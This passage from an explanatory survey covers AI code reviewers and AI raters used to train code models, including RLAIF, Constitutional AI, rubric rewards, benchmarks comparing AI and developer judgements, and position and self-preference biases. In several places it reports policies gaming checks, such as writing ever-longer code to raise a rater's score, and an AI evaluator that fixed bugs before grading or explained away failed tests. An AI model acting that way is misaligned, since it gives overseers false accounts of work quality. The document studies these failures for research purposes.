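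By the end of 2025, critics had moved from labelling experiments into daily engineering. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews every pull request, or proposed change to a shared code base, made by OpenAI's staff. Unlike CriticGPT, it can open the whole project and run code, which helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Staff change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

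The team deliberately gave up some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It describes the value of a comment as

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

If a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more, a comment is worth showing when its chance of being right is above about 21%. A style comment that saves at most five minutes at best breaks even, because checking it takes five minutes.

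Anthropic's reviewer uses several agents, which search for bugs in parallel and then try to filter out false positives. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The reviewer once flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

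If the figures mean what they seem to, that is a huge improvement on CriticGPT, which invented many bugs. But an engineer may ignore a dubious comment without marking it, and going by OpenAI's figure, nearly half of its reviewer's comments seem to lead to no change. In *CR-Bench-v2*, pairs of experts often disagreed on whether a reviewer's comment had found a real bug. Both companies also sell these tools. A review by Anthropic's tool costs $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted it would be practical for teams with many changes. But this isn't expensive compared with expert labelling, where a careful review can take most of an hour.

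### Helping a rater or replacing one

Neither company presents its reviewer as a substitute for people. Anthropic's doesn't approve changes, and Ticong's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* reported that OpenAI recommended its own as an additional reviewer. But OpenAI also uses automated checks to train its code models, and no person reviews the results before they affect the reward. Trębacz and colleagues argue that helping developers and training models require different checkers. A reviewer that helps a developer should leave out uncertain findings, while a checker used in training should catch as many problems as possible. False alarms matter less in training because they don't waste anyone's time, but a code model trained against an oversensitive checker may learn to write overcautious, stylised code.

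Even when a critic only assists a rater, its output can end up determining the decision. Suppose a rater alone finds half of all bugs, a critic finds 70%, and they miss bugs independently. If both search the program, together they find 85%. If the rater only goes through the critic's list and deletes what seems wrong, they find at most 70%. Contractors working with CriticGPT looked more like the second case. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, and the resulting reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's alone. The deletions suggest that contractors weren't simply accepting whatever the critic flagged, but they may well have assumed that code it didn't flag was correct. That is harder to notice, because when the critic misses a bug, there is no comment for the contractor to reject.

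Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They give no measurement of it, though they report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes. In a talk about the same system, Trębacz pairs over-reliance with the danger that models learn to game the checks. The two make each other worse, because if raters overlook whatever the critic overlooks, training rewards the errors that the critic misses, just as it previously rewarded the errors that raters missed on their own.

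At OpenAI, the same model writes code and reviews it as separate tasks, so it could easily have the same blind spots in both. The reviewer found known bugs less reliably in model-written code than in human code. Its comments led to changes 46% of the time on code written entirely by the model, compared with 53% on human code. Trębacz and colleagues find the overall results reassuring but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure gaming. If the reviewer finds fewer problems, the code may be better or its bugs may be better hidden.

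Over-reliance is easier to test, using planted bugs like those in the CriticGPT study. A team could insert bugs that its critic is known to miss, then have some raters review the programs with the critique and others without it. If the raters with the critique find fewer of those bugs, they are relying on it in place of their own reading. The team could then ask raters to record a first verdict before they see the critique, which would take more time but preserve a human review that is independent of the critic.

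## How does an AI take the place of a human rater?

In the CriticGPT experiments, a contractor still gave the final verdict. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI rater gives it, usually without a person looking at the individual case. Little else has to change, because the formulas for training a reward model or using DPO are the same whether the label comes from a person or an AI. Since the AI rater follows written instructions, a team can change its standards by editing those instructions instead of retraining contractors.

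### One pair in two orders

Take the two versions of `average` again. Program A crashes on an empty list, and program B returns `None`. The instructions to an AI rater might look like this:

```
Below are a request and two Python programs written for it.
Choose the one that a careful developer would rather maintain.
First check whether each program handles every input the request
allows, then consider names and structure. Do not favor a program
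for being longer.
```

Request: Write a function that averages a list of numbers.
Program 1: [program A]
Program 2: [program B]

Better program (1 or 2):
```

At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used prompts of this shape, sometimes with a few solved examples before the pair. The rater doesn't have to write out a verdict. The team read off the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescaled them to add up to 1. It then swapped the two responses, asked again and averaged the results. With invented numbers for the example:

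| Order | "1" | "2" | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B shown first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This rater chooses whichever program comes first, which is an extreme case of position bias. If it saw the programs in only one order, the label would depend on which one the prompt happened to list first. The average over both orders still favours B, because the rater's preference for B when B came first was stronger than its preference for A when A came first.

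The team can round this to "B is better" or keep the 0.6 as a soft label. The loss for the reward model then has a term for each program:

loss = −0.6 log σ(r_B − r_A) − 0.4 log σ(r_A − r_B)

The training loss is lowest when B's score is 0.41 above A's, just as it would be if 60 of 100 developers had chosen B. But the 0.6 is one model's estimate of the probability that B is better, and the share of developers who would choose B could be different.

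Lee and colleagues also tried having the rater write a reasoned assessment of both responses, which they added to the prompt before reading off the probabilities. This usually brought its labels slightly closer to human raters' labels.

### Anthropic's written principles

The method dates from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which used it to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution". Under one of them, the rater had to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

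In the first stage of training, a model answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. After several rounds of criticism and revision, the team fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of responses, and an AI rater compared each pair using another randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 harmlessness labels. The team mixed them with 135,296 human helpfulness labels, so people still supplied much of the feedback.

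Soft labels worked much better than rounded ones. But when the rater reasoned step by step before answering, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The team then limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the target gap between the two scores was no more than 0.41 even when the rater was nearly certain. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the older human labels had often rewarded evasive refusals, while the workers who tested the assistants had new instructions to prefer responses that explained the objection. AI feedback is more practical when instructions change like this, since changing a principle and relabelling takes far less effort than collecting tens of thousands of human judgements again.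 With too much training on the AI labels, however, the assistant became overly harsh or attached stock reassurances to its answers.

The same cycle of criticism and revision can make preference pairs for code. A model could criticise the email function from the first section for pasting a user's name into a database command, and then correct that line. The draft becomes the rejected program and the revision the chosen one. Bai and colleagues used only the revisions, as examples to imitate, whereas a pair also marks the draft as worse. Because the two programs share almost every line, the label shows fairly directly which change made the code better.

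The weakness of this method is that the label assumes the revised program is better, though nobody has compared it with the original. Bai and colleagues found that their model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were still generally less harmful. A program is easier to break than a text response, and some of the revisions in the CTRL experiments did break programs. A team that builds pairs this way should at least run both versions against the same tests.

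### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it couldn't show how AI labels compare with human ones. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in a study first released in 2023. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators compared the results with a baseline that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

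| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are within the margin of error, and evaluators who saw the two trained models' responses side by side had no clear preference. On harmlessness, the AI labels did better than the human labels, and the baseline scored 64%. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of labels did not improve on human labels alone.

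None of these tasks involved writing code. An evaluator can check a summary against a short Reddit post in a minute or two, but can miss a bug in a program even after reviewing it carefully. If evaluators like two sets of summaries equally, the summaries are probably about equally good. The same result for programs would be weaker evidence of equal quality, because both sets could contain faults that the evaluators missed.

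Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model. In this version, which they called direct RLAIF, the AI rater scores every response while the policy trains. It reads off the rater's probability for each score from 1 to 10 and takes the average:

score = Σ *i* × p(*i*), for *i* from 1 to 10

Suppose the rater gives a program a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 9 with probability 0.2. The score is 7.7, or about 0.49 after rescaling to a range from −1 to 1.

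A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Direct scoring avoids this problem, but a large model has to read every response, which can take a lot of compute. When both versions used the same small model as the rater, evaluators preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the rater was the same model as the starting policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by learning from its own judgements, at least in conversation. This fits the earlier finding that coding agents could often spot a flaw in code they had just written.

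### A trial on code

*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) is the closest early equivalent for programs. It uses 10,000 programming requests, each assigned one of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability or style. Four models, drawn from a pool of 14, responded to each request. GPT-3.5 then saw the four responses together, rated each from 1 to 5 and explained its ratings. The team paired the best- and worst-rated responses and used DPO to train CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 9,500 such pairs.

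AI raters also graded the result from 1 to 10. The last column shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests.

| CodeLlama 7B | GPT-3.5's score | GPT-4's score | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| Both | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

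Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score in GPT-3.5's ratings substantially, from 5.83 to 7.08. But GPT-3.5 had also chosen the training pairs, so this mostly shows that the model learned what GPT-3.5 rates highly. The same step raised the score in GPT-4's ratings by only 0.01 and reduced the share of problems solved by almost nine percentage points. The final model still solved more problems than the original, as Weyssow and colleagues emphasise, but this was due to the supervised fine-tuning, and the AI feedback undid most of the gain from fine-tuning.

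One likely reason is that the ratings had little to do with correctness. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to programs that passed their tests and to programs that failed them.

The instructions for readability were also narrow. Three of the four criteria and the descriptions of all five scores were about comments and documentation, and the instructions omitted names and structure. A rater that followed them would reward thorough commenting, the feature on which the three experts in the study of subjective preferences agreed least.

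Two of the researchers rated 100 of the final model's responses, and GPT-3.5's scores were often close to theirs. This is some evidence that GPT-3.5's ratings were reasonable, but the researchers didn't have people compare the model with and without DPO. The models are also very old, and a current rater would be far better at recognising wrong code. But the design would still be flawed if the same AI rater both trained and graded a model.

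### Better feedback or better examples?

A good result with AI feedback can also come from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the example responses. In 2024, many open models first learned to imitate responses from GPT-3.5, then trained on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the example responses too.

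One study started with several open models and used general requests that people had sent to chatbots. After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses, feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rates by more than ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses, with no feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. GPT-4 also judged the results, using the same instructions as in training, which should have favoured the models trained on its feedback.

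Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible responses, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's responses centre on the 80th and a weak student's on the 40th. Training the student on feedback about its own responses improves it, but less than imitating the teacher does, because few of the responses being compared are good. The same limit applies to any preference training.

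The *CodeUltraFeedback* results fit this account. GPT-4 had written the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the weaker GPT-3.5 gave the feedback, and the feedback added almost nothing, as judged by GPT-4. But this is only one experiment, and its preference pairs came mostly from other models.

The argument doesn't apply to human feedback, because a person, unlike a model, can't write an answer about as easily as compare two. It also doesn't help a company whose policy is already the strongest model available, since no better model exists to write the examples. Sharma and colleagues claim only that putting an AI into a procedure designed for human raters may not be the best use of it. In particular, a fair test of AI feedback needs a baseline that imitates the rater's own answers.

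### Rubrics as rewards

By 2026, much of the work on AI feedback had moved from asking which response is better to asking a series of narrower questions. The rubric for a request gives each criterion a weight, and an AI rater decides whether the response meets each one. *EvoRubrics* (2026) sets out the usual way to turn the decisions into a reward:

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

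Here is a small rubric for `average`. Program C is identical to A, except for a false comment that the function can safely average any list.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the mean of any non-empty list | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Returns a defined result for an empty list | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Uses clear names | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains a false comment | −4 | no | no | yes |
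| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The rubric shows the reasons for a reward, which a single label doesn't. It also settles questions that developers disagree about. A developer who wants an empty list to cause an error would drop the second criterion, and then A and B would both get the full reward.

Models often write the rubrics too, because every request needs its own. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, gives the rubric-writing model detailed rules. A negative criterion must describe visible harm, such as a misleading edit, not just the lack of something good. The rubric also can't reward an agent for running a relevant check and separately penalise it for not running one, since that would count the same behaviour twice.

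Even so, a rubric can omit what matters. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a response that names the right capital city but contains another factual error. The model-written rubric checked only the capital, so the response got the full reward. Without its second and fourth criteria, the rubric above would likewise give program C the full reward. A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the policy improves, because GRPO provides no training signal once every response meets every criterion. *EvoRubrics* therefore trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy.

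Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, is a well-documented case of a model that judges itself. For code, Moonshot used tests. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 compared pairs of its own responses using several sets of rubrics. Some described general qualities such as clarity, some were written by Moonshot's staff for particular kinds of request, and others were meant to prevent reward hacking, for example by forbidding responses that open with praise for the question. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge on existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating K2's judgement with results from tasks that a program can check, hoping this would also improve its judgement on matters of taste. The rubrics had the side effect of penalising hedging, so K2 may sound more certain than it should.

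Rubrics seem to add little where tests already work well. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 programming problems with tests. Adding a rubric score for the whole answer did not beat the tests alone on two of four benchmarks. Judging each step separately worked better, but only by 0.18 to 1.47 percentage points. All four benchmarks measured correctness, so the experiment doesn't show whether rubrics improve readability.

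AI raters are a more natural fit for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still look bad. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes an AI rater that uses a checklist for each page, averaging about 26 items. More than a third of the items concern whether the page functions, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout and ease of use. The rater ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but it matched the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons.

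When the rater had only the source code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team then also gave the rater recordings of the code running in a real browser. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses, a program carries them out, and the rater applies the checklist to the recordings. The policy's code stopped getting longer, and its test scores rose further.

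The team also used this rater to choose the best of four pages for each request and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the winners. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark that people grade. This is better evidence than *CodeUltraFeedback* offers, because people judged the outcome. But it doesn't show how the AI rater compares with a human one, because the team didn't train a version of the model on pages that people had chosen.

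In another of the team's methods, an AI interprets developers' reactions to the code instead of judging the code itself. Senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work, and a model labelled each of their replies as positive, negative or neutral. It had to quote the words that supported its label, and it recorded separately whether a complaint was fair. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next task.

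Training then made the work that preceded positive replies more likely and the work that preceded negative ones less likely, without needing pairs. The trained model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. People still supply the preferences here, but because of the AI they don't have to fill in a form.

### The work that people still do

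Somebody has to decide what the AI rater should look for. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and suggested that a larger group of people should rewrite them. For code, the choice might be whether a readable program needs many comments or few, or how to weigh clear names against faster loops. Human raters make such decisions one pair of programs at a time, whereas with an AI rater a few people make them once. Their instructions, including any mistakes in the wording, then apply to every program in the training run.

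People also choose which AI does the rating, and that choice can change the result. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of the same models' responses led to different conclusions about whether DPO had helped.

Developers who replace human raters with an AI have to check its judgments. The Qwen team built an AI evaluator for whole software projects and compared its scores with the results of each project's original tests. At first, the evaluator often read the code without running anything. Later versions sometimes repaired a bug before grading the program, or gave reasons to disregard a failed test. The team rewrote the evaluator's instructions each time it found such a problem. Between the first revision and the fourth, the share of cases in which the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth revision, with longer lists of prohibitions,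 lowered it to 59.6%.

The team could measure all this because it had tests to compare with. Tests don't show whether names, structure or comments are good, so a team can only check an AI's judgments of them against developers' judgments.

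## Do AI raters pick the code that developers pick?

An AI rater can be judged by two standards. Where a test or measurement can settle which program is better, the rater should pick that program, even if developers disagree. On matters of taste, such as how many comments a function needs, the rater should pick what developers pick. A rater can do well on one standard and badly on the other.

### Pairs with a known answer

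Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested developers and AI models on the same benchmark, CodePrefBench, in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. It has 1,364 pairs of programs, of which 1,219 have a known answer. In 660 of those, one program passes a thorough set of tests and the other fails. In 352, both programs work, but one needs fewer processor instructions. In the remaining 207, a security analyzer flags only one program.

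The team recruited 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. They took 7.8 minutes each on average, or 23.4 person-minutes per pair, which would cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. The largest AI model in the study cost about a hundredth as much. Guessing would give 50% in each row:

| Quality | Majority of three developers | Best AI model |
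|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 68.9% (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 81.2% (Mistral Large 2) |
| Security | 59.7% | 99.5% (Mistral Large 2) |

Developers were much better than AI raters at telling which program worked, probably because they could try the programs out. Models with 12 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance at judging correctness.

The developers' security score of 59.7 is low mainly because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and each tie earned only half a point. Those ties supply 37 of the 59.7 points. In the remaining pairs, the developers chose the secure program about 87% of the time. Like the contractors in the CriticGPT study, they overlooked many faults, but they seldom preferred the faulty program. In training, a tie does much less harm than a wrong label because it adds no information rather than false information.

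Ties also affect the comparison on efficiency. When the developers did choose a program, they chose the faster one about 78% of the time, close to the best model's 81.2%. (Some of the pairs they called ties were probably harder, so this slightly flatters them.)

The models' near-perfect security score may overstate their ability to spot flaws. The vulnerable programs came from an existing collection, and GPT-4o wrote all the secure versions. An AI rater could therefore score well by recognising GPT-4o's style, or by choosing whichever program had more precautions, without understanding the flaw. In the correctness pairs, people wrote the correct programs and models wrote the wrong ones. An AI rater that favoured model-written code would therefore do better on security and worse on correctness, which is the pattern in the table. Another possible explanation is that an insecure database command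 is easier to recognise on sight than a subtle bug, which may require working through the program step by step.

The instructions also affect how accurately AI raters judge code. In the main test, each prompt named the quality to judge. When Liu and colleagues removed that line for two small raters they had trained, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one and from 91.8% to 73.9% for the other. A model asked only which program is better may therefore miss flaws that it can find when told to look for them.

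These small raters came from CodeFavor, the team's method for training AI raters without human labels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model made some of the training pairs by rewriting commits as a worse and a better program. For the others, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a program, and the Llama model criticised and revised it. Training on both kinds of pair raised the average score of Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 68.0% to 77.7% across the three qualities, slightly above the Llama model's 76.1%. On correctness, however, Mistral Nemo reached only 58.8%.

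The researchers had removed all comments from the programs, since comments don't change what code does. When they put the comments back, the two small raters' accuracy on correctness fell, from 63.0% to 59.1% for one and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Training the raters on commented code still left their average scores lower than without comments. Liu and colleagues suspect that a good comment makes faulty code look right. Program C from the earlier example, which crashes on an empty list but has a comment calling it safe, could mislead a rater in this way. A team could avoid some of these errors by removing comments before asking about correctness and restoring them before asking about readability.

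All these models date from 2024. The best models have since nearly solved HumanEval, the source of many of the correctness pairs, so a current AI rater should do much better than 68.9%. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), an audit of AI raters for code, used harder problems. It had a GPT model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a programming-contest problem. The model chose correctly 80.0% of the time overall, 96.9% on the easy pairs and 60.2% on the hard ones. The low score on hard pairs partly results from how the benchmark defines "hard", which is by how often strong AI raters fail. The correct program also always came first, and the audit's other results show that the order of the programs can change the score considerably.

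### Pairs with only a preference

The other 145 pairs in CodePrefBench have no objective answer. Three developers judged each pair by which program they would rather use, and Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which no two of them chose different programs. Even on these pairs, the best AI model matched the developers 71.7% of the time.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI raters could predict which of two responses people had chosen while getting help with their own code. Its framework, TRACE, covers three ways of working with an AI: accepting completions in an editor, asking for an edit to selected code, and asking a question in a chat. The test used about 500 pairs of responses for each. The raters included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to judge, and small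 reward models.

Each general or specialised model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. This gives two measures of accuracy, and it is easy to confuse them. One counts only the pairs on which the rater chose the same response both times. The other, plain accuracy, appears to count a changed answer as wrong, which would explain how it can fall far below 50%. The table shows the rater with the highest order-consistent accuracy in each setting:

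| Setting | Order-consistent accuracy | Same rater's plain accuracy | Other people's agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Edit | 56.1% (Skywork Critic 70B) | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1 70B) | 24.4% | 70.0% |

Mittal and colleagues' main result, that the best raters are only 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, refers to the first column of figures, which covers only consistent answers. The second column gives plain accuracy on all answers. If plain accuracy counts changed answers as wrong, Atla Selene kept the same choice on only 36% of the chat pairs. GPT-5 mini would be more useful on the chat pairs, with 65.6% accuracy on consistent answers and 57.6% on all answers.

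The human figures rest on just 30 examples per setting, so each has a margin of error of about 13 to 17 points. For chat, the data can't show whether people predict a user's choice any better than the best AI rater does. They do suggest that no rater could get close to 100%, because other people often disagree with the user too. (HelpSteer3's agreement of 0.897 doesn't contradict this, since NVIDIA had already removed the outlying ratings.)

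Mittal and colleagues also examined what the raters and users seemed to care about. They drew up ten criteria for each setting, partly from engineers' comments and partly with a language model. Another model then compared the two responses in each pair on every criterion. The team used these comparisons to predict choices:

probability of choosing the second response = σ(Σ *wᵢ* × *sᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if the second response is better on criterion *i*, −1 if the first is, and 0 if they are equal. The weight *wᵢ* measures how strongly the criterion predicts the choice. The team calculated one set of weights for the users and another for each AI rater, then compared them.

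For completions, the AI raters put more weight than users on whether the logic fitted the task, and less on whether the code was explicit and clear. GPT-5's weight for logic was 0.57 higher than the users', so an advantage in logic multiplied its odds of choosing a completion by 1.8 times as much as it multiplied the users' odds. In one example, the task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than on that day. One completion handled every day in the same loop. The other set the first day's answer explicitly and started the loop on the second day. The user chose the explicit version, but five of the eight raters that answered consistently chose the shorter one.

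In chat, the AI raters overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued details specific to the user's problem. For edits, they tended to undervalue clarity, though Skywork Critic overvalued it.

The individual differences are less certain than the general pattern. The team found 35 significant differences in 390 comparisons (ten criteria, three settings and 13 raters), but about 20 would be expected by chance. Pooling the raters gave stronger evidence, with a significant gap in eight of the 30 combinations of criterion and setting. But every comparison in a setting uses the same estimate of the users' weights, so an error in that estimate would look like a bias that all the raters share.

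It also isn't clear that an AI rater should copy users in every respect. Users may accept a completion after looking at it for only a few seconds, so an AI rater that gives more weight to the logic could be a better guide for training. The AI raters' preference for long explanations in chat is harder to defend, because they were instructed not to let length influence them and users preferred shorter explanations.

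Some of the disagreement arises because people see things that the AI rater doesn't. Zhuo and colleagues built a benchmark for AI raters, BigCodeReward, from about 4,700 votes on BigCodeArena, the site where visitors try out two programs before voting. Fifteen models judged the programs from the code alone, then again with the results of running it, such as error messages or screenshots. They could choose either program or a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the scores aren't comparable with those from TRACE.

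Seeing the results helped 13 of the 15 models. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the voters rose from 56.7% to 62.3%, and that of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. The gains were especially large for programs that draw diagrams, where Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. But some models did worse, and InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The AI raters also saw only a program's first screen, whereas voters could click through it, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from faults that appear later. One way to address this is to give the AI rater browser recordings, as Alibaba's Qwen team did.

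Agreement may be even lower for developers who don't work in English. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people label the errors in 12,500 model-written code comments in Chinese, Dutch, English, Greek and Polish. AI raters came closer to the human labels than any other automatic method, but they missed important errors of language and meaning.

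### Position bias

In the last section's example, an AI rater chose whichever version of `average` came first. A simple model shows what swapping the order can repair:

probability of choosing the program shown first = σ(*b* + *d*)

Here *b* is the rater's bias towards the first position, and *d* is how much higher it rates the program shown first than the other one. The rater chose A with probability 0.6 when A came first and B with probability 0.8 when B came first. These figures imply that *b* is 0.90 and that the rater rates B higher than A by 0.49. Without position bias, it would choose B with probability σ(0.49), or 0.62, which is close to the 0.6 from averaging the two orders.

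Averaging works here because the team can read the rater's probabilities. If the rater reported only a verdict, it would choose the first program both times, because its leaning of 0.90 toward that position is larger than the difference of 0.49 between the programs. The two verdicts would cancel out, and its preference for B would be lost. Only pairs with a difference above 0.90 would get a consistent label.

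AI raters can favor either the first or the second program they're shown. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, picked the correct program 61.0% of the time when it came first and 44.3% when it came second. Qwen3-4B, a general model from the same company, did better when the correct program came second (75.4%) than when it came first (67.5%). A team therefore can't apply one standard correction to every rater.

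People have a position bias too. Mittal and colleagues kept only completions where the user had chosen the second option, because users who take the first may never have looked at the other. An AI rater that always chose the second option would therefore have scored 100% if the team had tested it only in the original order.

Telling an AI rater to ignore the order of the two options isn't enough to prevent order bias. TRACE's prompts did this, and GPT-5 still seems to have changed its answer on about a quarter of the edit pairs when the options were swapped. Discarding those pairs removes the most obvious errors, but it requires rating every pair twice. The remaining answers can still be wrong, and on edits, GPT-5's consistent answers matched the user's choice only 53.4% of the time.

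A reward model that scores each program separately has no position bias, because its input never contains both programs, but it can still predict users' choices poorly. GRM-Gemma-2B, one such model in TRACE, matched users' choices on 60.8% of completions but only 45.8% of edits, which is worse than guessing.

### Descriptions that change the verdict

Swapping the order also does nothing about information that stays attached to one program. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a short note about each program to the prompt while leaving the code unchanged. One note, for example, described the first program as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B then chose the correct program on code-generation tasks:

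| Description of the first program | Correct program first | Correct program second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Long and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |
| Written by the rater's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% |

With the note about tone, the rater chose the first program 92.6% of the time when that program was correct and 91.6% of the time when it was wrong, so correctness barely affected its choice. If the correct program had always come first in the test, the rater would have scored 92.6%, and the note would have seemed to make it an excellent rater.

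This model is very small, and a stronger one should be harder to sway, though notes also swayed the GPT model in the audit. On pairs of software tests, a note that the correct answer came with rich formatting and engaging trivia lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to about 61%. Several other notes raised its accuracy, but the audit reports this model's results only with the correct answer first, so those gains could also come from the model being easily swayed.

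Information like these notes can easily reach an AI rater in practice. A team that makes preference pairs from drafts and revisions might label them as such in the prompt. A policy can also write its own notes in code comments, and will learn to do so if they raise the reward. A team can remove labels and authors' names before rating, and comments too when it isn't judging readability. But variable and function names have to stay, and they can make a program look more careful than it is.

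### Self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own code above somebody else's may be right. To show a bias, researchers need independent evidence that the other code was at least as good.

Liu and colleagues found possible signs of self-preference when they compared ways of producing CodeFavor's training pairs. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 17.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's drafts without changes, and 21.6% of its own. The small model accepted 27.2% of its own. Liu and colleagues read this as self-preference, but there are simpler explanations. The large model's drafts were probably better, and the small model was probably worse at finding faults.

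The effect on training was clearer. A rater trained on pairs from the mixed arrangement averaged 75.3% on CodePrefBench, compared with 73.4% when the large model did both jobs and 68.2% when the small one did. Nearly all of the 1.9-point drop with the large model came from security, where accuracy fell from 95.7% to 89.4%, while accuracy on correctness stayed about the same. A model reviewing its own drafts may fail to mark the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, but the quality of the drafts also changed, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop.

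In Zhao and colleagues' audit, telling a model that its own family had written the first program made little difference. The GPT model's accuracy on code generation went from 80.0% to 79.9%. But this was only a label, and the model hadn't necessarily written anything like the program. If a model favours its own code because the style is familiar, hiding the author's name won't remove that bias.

A more effective precaution is to use a rater that didn't write either program. Zhuo and colleagues did something similar for AutoCodeArena, an automatic ranking of code models. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the rater and left it out of the ranking, but included other Claude models, two of which tied for second place. Katzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave higher scores to other models from their own family, so the precaution may have been incomplete. Any such favouritism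 wasn't enough to put a Claude model first, as GPT-5 won by a clear margin.

A company that trains a policy on its own model's ratings would need another company's model to take this precaution. It could also use a panel of raters from several companies, so that each one's preference for its own style counts for less. But averaging the panel's votes wouldn't remove biases that its members share. In TRACE, raters from different developers undervalued clear, explicit completions in much the same way.

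## Can older models be used to train newer ones?

A company that is about to train a new code model already has a cheap source of programs and labels: its previous model. The proposal is to use that model in a loop:

1. The existing model (the teacher) writes several programs for each request.
2. Tests and an AI rater discard the bad programs and rank the rest. The rater can be the teacher itself.
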